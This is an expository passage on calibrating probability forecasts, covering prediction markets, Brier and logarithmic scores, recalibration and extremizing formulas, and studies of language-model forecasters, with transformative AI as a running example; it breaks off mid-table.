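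Using 41.6 million Kalshi trades, Bartlett (2026) describes the problem in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* as too much betting on "yes" in markets that mostly end in "no". That sounds like the PredictionBook users' tendency to find events too likely. But excess betting on "yes" cannot be the whole explanation, because "yes" contracts priced above about 51 cents were slightly too cheap. The correction for Kalshi prices therefore moves them away from 50% at both ends.

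The traders themselves may overrate small probabilities by less than that. Bürgi and colleagues reproduce the bias with a model in which traders disagree modestly and exaggerate small probabilities only a little. They also cite a simple model by the economist Charles Manski in which a price of p is compatible with an average belief between p² and 2p − p². For a 5-cent contract, that is between 0.25% and 9.75%.

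A long wait for payment also distorts market prices. Someone who is sure that an event won't happen can sell a "yes" contract at 5 cents, which in effect means paying 95 cents now to receive $1 when the question closes. If that takes ten years, the profit is about 0.5% a year, often less than a savings account pays. A market on whether transformative AI will arrive within ten years could therefore stay at 5 cents even if every trader thought the chance was close to zero.

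### Language models as forecasters

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that language models also avoid extreme probabilities. When given news sources and current market prices, the models usually gave less extreme probabilities than the market, even when the market price was near 0% or 100%. Llama 4 Scout was especially unlikely to give probabilities close to 100%, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the market price.

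This comparison covers only markets that ended in "yes", where a higher forecast always looks better in hindsight. A model's forecast of 85% where the market gives 97% may be underconfident, or it may reflect a real reason for doubt that happened not to matter. Telling these apart would require checking how often events the model put at 85% happened, including in markets that ended in "no".

Training can also have the opposite effect and make a model's forecasts more extreme. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model trained with rewards for its forecasts of real events. With a standard training method, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. It gave zero probability to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times in a press conference, which was unlikely but clearly possible. With a modified method,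 the share in those two ranges fell to 7.9%. Developers can therefore train a model to be more or less cautious near the extremes, and they can also recalibrate its forecasts afterwards.

A more recent test, *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), averaged seven models' forecasts for football matches and found no consistent error in either direction. Outcomes happened about as often as the models predicted, although this was less true in some probability ranges. The models' favoured result was right 73.1% of the time when they were most confident and 49.8% when they were least confident. But a football match rarely justifies a probability of 1%, let alone 0.1%, so good calibration there tells us little about how well the same models would forecast very unlikely events.

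### How many forecasts it takes to test a small probability

Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.1% chance to each of 300 independent events, and none of them happens. At 95% confidence, this record rules out only true rates above about 1%, which is ten times the forecast. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no events would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, or about e^(−300p), which falls to 5% when 300p is about 3. In general, when none of n forecast events happens, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/n. Ruling out rates above 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 forecasts with no events, and ruling out rates above one in a million takes about three million.

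A clean record can still count as evidence for the forecaster. The chance of seeing no events in 300 forecasts is 74% if the true rate is 0.1%, but only 5% if it is 1%. At a true rate of 0.5%, the chance is 22%, so someone who suspects that the forecaster's probabilities are five times too low has little reason to change their mind. If one of the 300 events does happen, the upper bound on the true rate rises to about 1.6%.

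It is much easier to show that a small probability is too low than to show that it is right. If three of the 300 events happen, that is strong evidence that 0.1% was too low, because at a true rate of 0.1% the chance of three or more is only about 0.4%. This is why Fischhoff and colleagues needed only a few hundred quiz answers to show that odds of a million to one were overconfident.

The bound assumes that the forecasts are independent, and most forecasts aren't. If 1,000 people say that a government will not fall this year, they will all be right or all be wrong, so their forecasts amount to little more than one test. The number of separate questions is a better guide to how small a probability a record can test than the number of forecasts. The table gives the lowest upper bound that each record could support if every question or event in it had received a near-zero forecast and none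 had happened. The real limits are higher, because most of the forecasts were not close to zero.

| Record | Separate questions, forecasts or events | Lowest possible upper bound (3/n) | Smallest probabilities the record separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, first analysis | 48 questions | 6.3% | 1% to 5% in one group |
| Good Judgment Project | 344 questions | 0.9% | 95% confidence from certainty |
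| Canadian analysts | 1,514 forecasts | 0.2% | 0% from 10% |
| Kalshi | 12,403 events | 0.02% | 1 cent from 2 cents |
| PredictionBook | 14,033 questions | 0.02% | 0% to 10% in one group |

The last column shows a separate limit. Kalshi has enough events to test a probability of 0.1%, but its traders cannot state one because the lowest price is 1 cent. The PredictionBook chart groups everything below 10% together, so it cannot distinguish a user who always said 0.01% from one who always said 9%. So none of these records can show whether a person who says 0.1% about transformative AI should have said 1%. They can show whether the person is reliable at 5% or 10%, but anything smaller involves extrapolation.

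### Brier scores, logarithmic scores and incentives

Tournaments usually score each forecast and average the results, so the choice of score determines how much an error near zero worsens the average. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score, written so that lower is better, is −ln(q) nats, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Both are proper scoring rules, which means forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe.

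If the true chance is 1%, a forecaster who says 0.1% instead of 1% increases their expected Brier loss by (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081. Their expected logarithmic loss increases by 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999), or about 0.014 nats.

| True chance | Forecast | Expected loss, Brier | Expected loss, logarithmic (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.9% | 0.000081 | 0.00016 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
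| 1% | 0.01% | 0.000098 | 0.036 |
| 1% | 0% | 0.0001 | infinite |
| 84% | 100% | 0.0256 | infinite |

If an event's true probability is 1%, a forecast of 0.1% adds 0.000081 to the expected Brier penalty, the same as a forecast of 50.9% when the true probability is 50%. On the logarithmic score, the first error adds an expected 0.014 nats, almost 90 times as much as the second. A forecast of 99.9% when the true probability is 99% gets the same penalties as the 0.1% forecast.

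Under the Brier score, researching whether a risk is 1% or 0.1% will hardly change a forecaster's result, so a busy forecaster may as well write 0%. The Good Judgment Project used Brier scores, which may be one reason so many of its forecasters claimed certainty. The logarithmic score makes the research worthwhile, but a single 0% forecast for an event that then happens permanently ruins a forecaster's average. A nervous forecaster might therefore never go below 1%, even when the right probability is one in a million.

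Both the Brier score and the logarithmic score take many forecasts to reveal such errors. If the true chance is 1% and the forecast is 0.1%, the expected loss from forecasting too low reaches twice its standard error after roughly 2,000 independent forecasts on the Brier score and about 1,100 on the logarithmic score. The logarithmic penalty is much larger, but it also varies much more by chance, because nearly all of it comes from the few events that happen.

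Prizes for the top-ranked forecaster can reward overconfidence under either score. Suppose two people forecast 50 independent events, each with a true chance of 1%. One says 1% every time and the other says 0.1%. The second person's forecasts are worse, but there is a 61% chance that none of the events happens, in which case that person wins on both scores.

The choice of score can also affect a correction. Mandel and Barnes rounded corrected forecasts of 0.8% down to 0% and 99.2% up to 100% to keep them on the analysts' own scale. By their measure, which uses squared differences like the Brier score, this increased the average distance from perfect calibration only from 4.2 to 4.6 percentage points. On the logarithmic score, the rounded forecasts would have an infinite loss if even one event forecast at 0% occurred.

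### Judging forecasts only after a surprise

People tend to check forecasts after a financial crash or an election upset, when they ask who saw it coming, rather than at random. Tichy (2023) explains why this makes good forecasts look bad in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, which develops an argument that Sebastian Lerch and colleagues published in 2017. Lerch and colleagues called the problem the "forecaster's dilemma" because a forecaster who expects people to check only after disasters does best by exaggerating the danger.

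For example, suppose 1,000 independent events each have a true chance of 1%, and about ten of them happen. One forecaster gave every event 1% and another gave every event 20%. Over all 1,000 events, the first has an average Brier score of about 0.010 and the second about 0.046 (lower is better), because the second also gave 20% to the roughly 990 events that didn't happen. A journalist who looks only at the ten that happened will conclude that the second forecaster was far more perceptive.

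The remedy is to group forecasts by what the forecaster said instead of by what happened, as with the forecaster who judged 300 events. Tichy gives the example of a supermarket that predicts how many of each item it will sell. The forecast was too high for every item that sold nothing, because nobody can predict negative sales, but this would happen even if the forecasts were good. A fair check is whether the items with predicted sales of about five sold five on average.

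This bias can favor either high or low forecasts. If transformative AI arrives soon, people will praise those who gave it a high probability, but they should also ask what else those forecasters called likely. If it doesn't arrive, each uneventful year will make the lowest forecasts look best, including any that were far too low. Developers or journalists who pick out an AI result because it surprised them are selecting a case in which the typical forecast was wrong.

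### Whether tournaments say anything about rare disasters

Forecasts of rainfall, losses or economic growth usually give a probability for every possible amount, and the extreme amounts form the tail of the distribution. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, propose checking the tail in two steps. The first is to compare how often rain exceeds a high threshold, such as 100 mm in a day, with the average probability that the forecasts gave for exceeding it. The ratio of the two should approach 1 as the threshold rises. The second is to check how far the rain exceeded the threshold on the days when it did. If the forecasts gave a one-in-ten chance that rain above 100 mm would also exceed 150 mm, it should do so on about one in ten of those days.

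Both checks are necessary. A forecaster who gives half the true probability to every amount above 100 mm will pass the second check and fail the first. The first check also guards against the bias from looking only at disasters, because it also counts the dry days. Ordinary scores cannot replace these checks, because a forecast can have the wrong shape in the tail while misplacing so little probability that its expected score hardly changes. Allen and colleagues show that combining several proper scores doesn't solve this problem.

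Checking tail calibration still requires a record of extreme outcomes. Rain gauges have recorded extreme rainfall, but world output has never grown by more than 15% in a year, so this method can't check a forecast that AI will cause such growth. Yes-or-no events have no scale of severity, so only the first check can be applied to them.

In 2022 Nassim Taleb, who writes about extreme risks, and Philip Tetlock, the co-leader of the Good Judgment Project, argued about this limit. Taleb and his co-authors objected to using tournaments to assess the tails of distributions, and called the superforecasting programme a "masquerade". They argued for extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that models the largest values of a quantity. They were concerned with fat-tailed risks, in which a single event can outweigh everything that came before it. Slightly better forecasts of next year's average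 temperature are of little use if they miss a one-in-10,000 chance of a sudden three-degree rise.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that the tournaments were never meant to measure such risks. The tournaments were meant to improve intelligence analysts' answers to questions that would soon resolve, so the organisers chose events with a chance between 10% and 90%. Tetlock and colleagues do expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, but say that neither side knows how quickly. They accept that rare disasters need other measures, such as the logarithmic score, which heavily penalises forecasters who give almost no chance to a rare event that then happens.

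In their hypothetical example, superforecasters who warn of half the events that happen also give false alarms for 16% of those that don't, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. If one event in ten happens, about 26% of the superforecasters' warnings are right, against 15% of the ordinary forecasters'. If one in 1,000 happens, the figures are 0.3% and 0.16%. So even if the superforecasters' skill carried over fully to such rare events, which nobody has tested, more than 99% of their warnings would be false alarms. That could still be acceptable if the disaster were terrible enough and cheap enough to prevent.

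Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether society can do without such probabilities. Taleb and his co-authors favour precaution against risks that could spread through a whole system, even if that means many false alarms, though they admit that some claims of risk are frivolous. Tetlock and colleagues answer that telling frivolous claims from serious ones already requires judging probabilities. Without such judgments, they argue, anyone with a frightening story could block genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator. This is a good reply to someone who wants to avoid probabilities altogether, but it doesn't show that tournament winners are the right people to supply them.

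Tetlock and colleagues see a more modest role for tournaments in testing early warnings. They ask what a prudent US president would have done in autumn 2019 after raising their estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%, and whether the president would have been more likely to act on advice from people with a proven record. Forecasters can build such a record by predicting the smaller events that often come before a disaster. They acknowledge that it may take centuries to find out who was well calibrated about the disasters themselves, and that even then the evidence would come from a single run of history.

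## Formulas for adjusting one person's forecast

A track record can show that a forecaster is too sure at 5% or 10%. Using that finding to correct a forecast of 0.1% requires a formula, and each formula is based on assumptions about the kind of error. In the formulas below, p is the stated probability, q is the adjusted probability and b is the target. The example is again the forecaster who gives transformative AI a 0.1% chance of arriving within ten years.

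### Linear mixing

The simplest method takes a weighted average of the forecast and the target:

q = (1 − w)p + wb

Here w is the weight on the target. With a weight of 10% and a target of 50%, the forecast of 0.1% becomes 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5.1%. With a target of 2%, it becomes 0.29%.

Linear mixing assumes that the forecast has a probability w of being worthless, and that b is the best estimate in that case. The method suits a forecaster who is usually reliable but occasionally misreads a question or trusts an argument with a hidden flaw. It is less suitable for someone who exaggerates a little every time.

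The adjusted probability cannot fall below w times b, however small the forecast is. With a weight of 10% and a target of 50%, every adjusted probability lies between 5% and 95%. Forecasts of 0.1% and one in a million become 5.1% and 5.0%, almost the same, even if the forecaster had good reasons for telling them apart. Mixing does keep a set of probabilities consistent, though. If the forecasts for several possible arrival dates add up to 100%, and the targets for those dates do too, the adjusted probabilities also add up to 100%.

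### Shrinking in log-odds

The second method takes the weighted average on the log-odds scale, which mathematicians write as "logit":

logit(q) = g·logit(p) + (1 − g)·logit(b)

When g is below 1, the forecast moves towards the target. A forecast of 0.1% has log-odds of −6.91, and multiplying by a g of 0.7 gives −4.83. A target of 50% has log-odds of zero and adds nothing, so the adjusted probability is 0.79%. A target of 2% has log-odds of −3.89, and multiplying by 1 − g, or 0.3, gives −1.17. The total is then −6.00, which is a probability of 0.25%.

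| Target | 0.1% after log-odds shrinking (g = 0.7) | 0.1% after linear mixing (w = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.79% | 5.1% |
| 2% | 0.25% | 0.29% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.09% |

In the last row, the correction lowers the forecast, because 0.1% is ten times the target. A critic who thinks the forecaster is too sure, but who starts from 0.01%, should therefore want a lower forecast.

Log-odds shrinking assumes that every forecast contains some error. Suppose the true log-odds of different events vary around the target with variance τ², the forecaster's errors have variance σ², and both follow a bell curve. The best estimate of the true log-odds then uses g = τ²/(τ² + σ²). A g of 0.7 means that 30% of the variance in the forecaster's log-odds is error.

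*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) used the same ratio on ordinary probabilities. The paper estimated the error of a forecaster built on the language model GPT-5.1 by running it ten times on each question. This method needs no record of outcomes, but it only detects errors that change from one run to the next, so a forecaster that underrates AI progress by the same amount in every run would look perfectly reliable by this measure.

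The method sets no minimum for the adjusted forecast. With a target of 50%, a very small forecast p becomes roughly p to the power g. If g is 0.7, a forecast of 0.1% rises about eightfold, and one in a million rises 63-fold, to 0.0063%. A forecast of exactly 0% stays at 0%, and Han and Budescu list 0%, 50% and 100% as the three values that this version never changes. A 0% forecast can be corrected only by first replacing it with a small number. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) uses one in a million, which would become 0.0063%. Using 0.01% instead would give 0.16%, so the result depends largely on the replacement.

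Log-odds shrinking can also leave the probabilities of three or more outcomes no longer adding up to 100%. If three possible outcomes have probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1%, shrinking each towards one third with a g of 0.7 gives a total of 98.8%, so the user has to rescale them.

### Minimum probabilities and wrongly recorded answers

Clamping raises every probability below a floor f to f, and lowers every probability above 1 − f to 1 − f. Probabilities in between stay the same. With a floor of 1%, forecasts of 0.1% and one in a million both become 1%, but a forecast of 1.1% doesn't change. The table compares the three methods, using a target of 2% for the first two.

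| Stated probability | Linear mixing (w = 10%) | Log-odds shrinking (g = 0.7) | Clamping (floor of 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.29% | 0.25% | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 0.20% | 0.002% | 1% |
| 0% | 0.20% | 0% | 1% |

If the target for arrival stays at 2%, a forecast of 99.9% becomes 90.1% with linear mixing, 97.5% with log-odds shrinking and 99% with clamping.

A floor cannot apply to every question, as the example of the 3,650 days showed. The best argument for using one in a tournament is that the organisers sometimes record the wrong answer. If they do so with probability e, whichever answer is right, the chance that they record a "yes" is (1 − e)p + e(1 − p). When e is 1%, an event with a true chance of 0.1% has about a 1.1% chance of being recorded as a "yes". This formula is the same as linear mixing with a target of 50% and a weight of 2e, so the argument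 supports a small amount of mixing rather than a hard floor.

Language models sometimes make this allowance themselves. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several language-model agents research a question separately. One question was whether, according to Wikipedia, César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The model lowered its forecast from 98% to 97%, partly to allow for a small "Wikipedia-update" risk. Alur and colleagues consider this too cautious, and their usual correction would turn 97% into 99.8%. But if the page had a 1% chance of being wrong, 99.8% would be too high.

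A tournament player should allow for clerical errors in the recorded answer, because the score depends on it, but someone deciding how to prepare for transformative AI should not, because those errors don't affect whether it arrives.

### Why 50% is not a neutral target

People often shrink log-odds by multiplying them by g without mentioning a target, which amounts to choosing 50% as the target. That makes sense for a quiz with two options, where someone who knows nothing has an even chance of being right. A forecast about transformative AI also has two possible answers, but they needn't be equally likely.

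Han and Budescu extend the formula to questions with more options. For a question with C options, their target is 1/C, the probability of each option if all were equally likely. Suppose a survey asks when transformative AI will arrive and offers ten periods, the first being the next ten years. The target is then 10%, and with a g of 0.7, a stated 0.1% for the first period becomes 0.41%. With a hundred options, the target would be 1% and the result 0.20%. The forecaster knows the same things in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the number of options in the survey.

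A target of 50% can also move detailed predictions in the wrong direction. Suppose someone gives a 35% chance to a particular company building transformative AI in a particular year, using a particular method. Shrinking towards 50% raises this to 39%, although forecasts of such detailed scenarios usually have more reason to be lowered. A better target is the probability that a reasonable person would give before hearing the forecaster's argument, though this is hard to estimate for an unprecedented event.

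For the forecast of 0.1%, the choice of target matters more than the choice of formula. Changing the target from 50% to 0.01% divides the result by about 16 with log-odds shrinking and by about 56 with linear mixing. Switching between the two formulas changes the result by a factor of 6.5 when the target is 50%, and by less than 2 when the target is 2% or 0.01%. The formula can matter more for a forecast of one in a million, where the two results differ by a factor of about 100 even when both formulas use a target of 2%.

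### Estimating the correction from past forecasts

Someone with a record of past forecasts can estimate g instead of guessing it. The usual method is logistic regression, which finds the values of a and g that make the recorded outcomes most likely under the formula:

logit(q) = a + g·logit(p)

Machine-learning researchers call this Platt scaling. Guthrie and Franck (2024) explain in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* that the shift, a, makes the average forecast match the share of events that happened. The slope, g, spreads the forecasts out or pulls them together.

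The fitted line also implies a target, because the shift a corresponds to (1 − g)·logit(b). A slope of 0.7 and a shift of −1.17 imply a target of 2%, while leaving out the shift sets the target to 50%. When the slope is close to 1, a small change in the shift moves the implied target a lot. At a slope of 0.95, a shift of −0.1 implies a target of 12%, and a shift of −0.2 implies 1.8%. A forecaster who doubles the odds of everything has a slope of exactly 1 and a shift of −0.69, so there is no target, and the correction halves the odds.

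A shift fitted to forecasts that an event will happen does not work for forecasts that it won't. Guthrie and Franck therefore adjust the probability that the event will happen and subtract the result from 100%, instead of putting the probability that it won't happen through the formula.

Estimating the slope well takes a lot of data. Guthrie and Franck spread out a set of ice hockey forecasts as far as possible while keeping the probability that they were well calibrated above a chosen threshold. Lowering that threshold from 99% to 95% widened the range of the forecasts from 26–78% to 10–91%, nearly doubling their spread in log-odds. Doubling the slope has a modest effect on most hockey forecasts, but it would turn a 0.1% forecast into about one in a million.

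An estimate of g can be almost meaningless when it is based on very little data. Han and Budescu give the example of two economic forecasters who predicted the same inflation figure in a 2001 European Central Bank survey. The best-scoring values of g were 0.62 for the first, whose forecast needed shrinking, and 3.91 for the second, whose forecast needed strong extremizing. Each value fits a single known outcome, so neither is a sensible correction for that person's next forecast.

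A compromise is to combine a person's own record with everyone else's. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* does this for groups of questions. It takes a weighted average of the slope and shift fitted to one group and those fitted to all questions. The group's own values get a weight of n/(n + 50), where n is the number of resolved questions in the group. Applied to people, this rule would give a person's own values one sixth of the weight after 10 resolved forecasts and half after 50.

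Forecasts of the same question shouldn't count as separate evidence. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tests its correction by leaving out one forecast at a time, fitting the formula to the rest and applying it to the missing one. According to the paper, the results may be too optimistic because other forecasts of the same question can remain in the data used to fit the formula.

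Isotonic regression replaces the straight line with a staircase that never goes down. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that this can correct more complicated errors than Platt scaling but needs more data to avoid fitting noise. The forecasts nearest 0% share the lowest step, so they all get the same adjusted probability, which is the fraction of those events that happened. If none of them happened, the adjusted probability is 0%.

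### How well corrections transfer between language-model forecasters

Language models are useful for testing these formulas because researchers can collect thousands of forecasts from the same system. Alur and colleagues found that their models' forecasts were too close to 50%, such as 60% where about 85% would have been right. They therefore used a slope above 1, which moves forecasts away from 50%. They took a fixed value of √3, or about 1.73, from Neyman and Roughgarden's earlier work on combining forecasts, to avoid fitting the slope too closely to their own test questions. They compared several corrections on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public test for AI forecasters.

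| Correction | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 |
| Platt scaling with a fixed slope of √3 | 0.1076 |
| Platt scaling fitted to other questions in the same test | 0.1071 |
| Platt scaling fitted to a different set of questions | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression fitted to other questions in the same test | 0.1097 |
| Isotonic regression fitted to a different set of questions | 0.1134 |

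Superforecasters scored 0.1110 on the same questions, so the correction moved the language models from slightly behind them to slightly ahead. The final difference was not statistically significant. When Alur and colleagues fitted the corrections to a different set of questions, Platt scaling kept about half of its benefit and isotonic regression kept about a seventh.

Even the fixed slope did not improve a newer model's forecasts. Yuan and colleagues, who include one of the main developers of the AIA Forecaster, applied it to their GPT-5.1 forecaster on ForecastBench questions from mid-2026. The Brier score rose from 0.1517 to 0.1542, which is 1.7% worse. The same correction had improved the AIA Forecaster's score by 5.6%.

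Shrinking did little to improve the GPT-5.1 forecaster's score either. Yuan and colleagues moved each forecast towards the average for a cluster of related questions. The linear versions improved the score by 0.9% and 1.6%, while a log-odds version worsened it by 2.3%. This is a poor test of shrinking towards a base rate because each cluster included questions with very different probabilities, such as a question and its opposite. Linear shrinking towards 0%, which lowers every forecast, improved the score by 1.2%.

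In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) found that language models were overconfident, the opposite of what Alur and colleagues reported. One possible reason is that Dai and colleagues corrected single forecasts, whereas the AIA Forecaster combines ten. They fitted corrections to questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, a prediction market. On new questions from those sites, Platt scaling reduced the average gap between Qwen3-32B's forecasts and actual frequencies from 11.1 percentage points to 7.9, and isotonic regression reduced it to 4.0. On questions from Kalshi, the same corrections increased the gap from 9.7 points to 14.8 and 14.1, respectively.

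Dai and colleagues did better on Kalshi with a small language model that takes both the question and the forecast as input. It reduced the gap to 5.9 points. A correction can therefore carry over if it accounts for the kind of question, but one that uses only the stated probability adjusts a 10% forecast about an election the same way as a 10% forecast about a new technology.

The data used to fit a correction can also be unrepresentative. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that questions written from news reports include too many events that happened, because journalists rarely report that nothing happened. A shift fitted to such questions would raise forecasts of rare events too much. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) avoids the problem of transfer by fitting Platt scaling separately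 in each field, which removes most of the untrained models' excess Brier score. The paper presents this as a measure of what recalibration could achieve, not as a practical method, because it requires known answers from the same field. Nobody has such answers for transformative AI.

### Why corrections fitted to ordinary forecasts may fail at 0.1%

Even a large record from the right field may contain few forecasts near 0.1%. Suppose a researcher estimates a g of 0.7 from forecasts between 5% and 95%. Those forecasts have log-odds between −2.9 and 2.9, while 0.1% has log-odds of −6.9. A researcher who applies the same g at 0.1% assumes that the line stays straight more than twice as far from zero as the data extend.

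Two very different formulas may fit the data almost equally well. Between 5% and 95%, linear mixing with a weight of 14% and a target of 50% stays within about 3.3 percentage points of log-odds shrinking with a g of 0.7. Both turn a forecast of 5% into about 11%. Telling them apart in this range would take roughly 700 independent forecasts near 20%, where they differ most. At 0.1%, however, log-odds shrinking gives 0.79% and linear mixing gives 7.1%.

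Two methods called Platt scaling can treat forecasts near 0% differently. Alur and colleagues apply the formula to the log-odds of the forecast, so the adjusted probability keeps falling as the forecast approaches 0%. Dai and colleagues apply it to the probability itself, so the adjusted log-odds approach a fixed number, which sets a floor on the adjusted probability.

Brier scores help little in choosing between such formulas, because they mostly reflect forecasts in the middle of the scale. In the AIA Forecaster test, the largest improvements came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%. A slope of √3 would turn 0.1% into about 1 in 157,000, but the improvement in the AIA Forecaster's average score is hardly any evidence for a change that large.

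Researchers can correct this part of the scale separately if the rare events have happened often enough. *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (Wessel and Allen, 2026) tested such a method on forecasts of German electricity prices, which sometimes fall below zero when generation exceeds demand. The forecasts gave a probability for every possible price and were well calibrated overall, but they exaggerated how far below zero prices would fall. A standard recalibration increased the calibration error for negative prices from 0.0611 to 0.0636, although the overall error stayed very small.

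Their method first corrects the forecasts of how low the price would go, using only the hours with negative prices. It then rescales the total probability of a negative price to match how often negative prices occurred. This reduced the calibration error for negative prices to 0.0051 but made the forecasts slightly less accurate overall.

Prices were negative in only 1.9% of hours between 2015 and 2020, but at that rate the six months of data used for each correction would contain about 80 hours with negative prices. Only the second step could apply to a yes-or-no forecast of transformative AI. Since transformative AI has never arrived, matching its past frequency would mean lowering every forecast to 0%.

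## Why averages of many forecasts may need the opposite correction

Shrinking suits a single forecaster who is too sure, but the average of many people's forecasts is often too cautious. This can happen even when every forecaster is well calibrated. Extremizing corrects it by moving the average further from its starting point. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give two causes for this caution in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*.

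### Uneven errors and missing information

The first is the end-of-scale effect. Forecasts near 0% or 100% have more room to err towards 50% than away from it, which pulls their average towards 50%. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1%. One forecaster gives a tenth of the right odds, another the right odds, and a third ten times the right odds. Their probabilities are 0.1%, 1% and 9.2%, which average 3.4%. Taking the median or averaging the log-odds would give 1%.

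Baron and colleagues first thought that this was the full explanation, and were puzzled to find that extremizing improved the median too. Their second explanation is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence and knows it. Someone whose evidence points strongly to "yes" may say 70% instead of 90%, because the evidence they haven't seen could point the other way. This caution is sensible for one person, but the group has seen more evidence than any member, and its average is only about as confident as a typical member.

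*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates this with a basket containing a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Somebody draws one at random, and two forecasters each see a flip land heads. The odds that the coin is two-headed start at 1 to 1. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so each forecaster arrives at 2 to 1, or 67%. If they saw different flips, anyone who knew both results would double the odds twice and reach 4 to 1, or 80%, so the average of 67% is too low. If they saw the same flip, 67% is right. Both forecasts are 67% in either case, so we can't tell from them alone whether the average needs extremizing.

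The same calculation works for any number of forecasters who start from a common probability b and have entirely separate evidence:

logit(q) = logit(b) + [logit(p₁) − logit(b)] + … + [logit(pₙ) − logit(b)]

Here "separate" means that if you already knew the outcome, knowing one forecaster's evidence wouldn't help you predict another's. The formula averages the log-odds and multiplies the average's distance from b by n. If all the forecasters have the same evidence, the average should not be adjusted. Most real groups are somewhere between these two cases.

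### Why the base rate matters more than 50%

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, use the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast because it is further from 10%, even though it is closer to 50%. They therefore define extremizing as moving the average further from the prior probability, which everybody would have given before seeing any particular evidence. Baron and colleagues, among others, define it as moving the average away from 50%.

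The two definitions can lead to opposite corrections. Suppose the probability of rain in Phoenix starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and two forecasters have separate evidence that each triples the odds. Each forecaster arrives at odds of 1 to 3 and says 25%. Together, their evidence triples the odds twice, to 1 to 1, or 50%. In log-odds, doubling the average forecast's distance from 10% gives this answer, while doubling its distance from 50% gives 10%, the probability before either forecaster's evidence.

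The choice of starting point matters just as much for transformative AI. When a group's average forecast is 5%, extremizing should lower it if the members started from 20%, but raise it if they started from 1%.

### When the average should move back

*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) proves that any weighted average of differing, well-calibrated forecasts is underconfident overall. Suppose two people forecast rain in Phoenix. One knows only the base rate and says 10%, while the other knows the base rate, has also studied the clouds, and says 40%. The right answer is 40%, but the average is 25% because it dilutes the second forecaster's evidence with the first's less informed forecast.

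This result holds on average over many events, but the reverse correction can still be right for some of them. In the models of Lichtendahl and colleagues, extremizing is usually right when each forecaster has private evidence, because a simple average gives too much weight to the prior they all started from. Extremizing becomes less appropriate as forecasters share more evidence that the person combining their forecasts hasn't seen. If they share enough of it, that person should move the average back towards the prior.

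In one of their examples, two analysts estimate the chance that a loan will default. Both regard every default rate as equally likely, so they start at 50%. Each then looks at two past loans and estimates the chance as (defaults + 1)/(loans + 2). The first analyst sees two defaults and says 75%. The second sees one and says 50%, so the average is 62.5%.

If the analysts looked at four different loans, three of the four defaulted, so the right answer is 4/6, or 66.7%, and the average needs extremizing. If they had one loan in common, it must have defaulted, because the first analyst saw only defaults. That leaves two defaults among three loans, so the right answer is 3/5, or 60%, and the average needs to move towards 50%.

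Lichtendahl and colleagues also tested their method on forecasts by three machine-learning models. The best version extremized the average for 79.6% of about a million home loans and 81.3% of about 73,000 used cars, so the reverse was better for roughly a fifth of cases. The gains were small, with the average logarithmic loss for the loans falling from 0.2347 to 0.2327. A simpler method with no base rate reached 0.2329.

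Extremizing can also be unnecessary when forecasters neglect the base rate. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (Kong, Wang and Wang, 2024) studies people who give the base rate less weight than they should. If the two Phoenix forecasters gave it half its proper weight in log-odds, they would start from odds of 1 to 3 instead of 1 to 9, and each would say 50% after seeing their evidence. Each would be overconfident, but their average of 50% would be what the combined evidence justifies. Doubling its distance from 10% would give 90%. In the paper's experiment, the simple average did better across all participants than the corrections the paper proposed, although some of those corrections did better among people who neglected the base rate.

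### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

Before correcting a group forecast, an analyst has to choose how to calculate it. Suppose five people give transformative AI a 0.01%, 0.1%, 2%, 10% and 30% chance of arriving within ten years. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by five, and the median is the middle probability. The geometric mean of odds is the fifth root of the product of the five odds, which is equivalent to averaging the log-odds. The last column of the table shows each result after extremizing it with a slope of 1.5 and a prior of 2%.

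| Method | Group forecast | If the lowest forecast were 1 in a million | If the highest forecast were 60% | Original group forecast after extremizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 8.4% | 8.4% | 14.4% | 16.3% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
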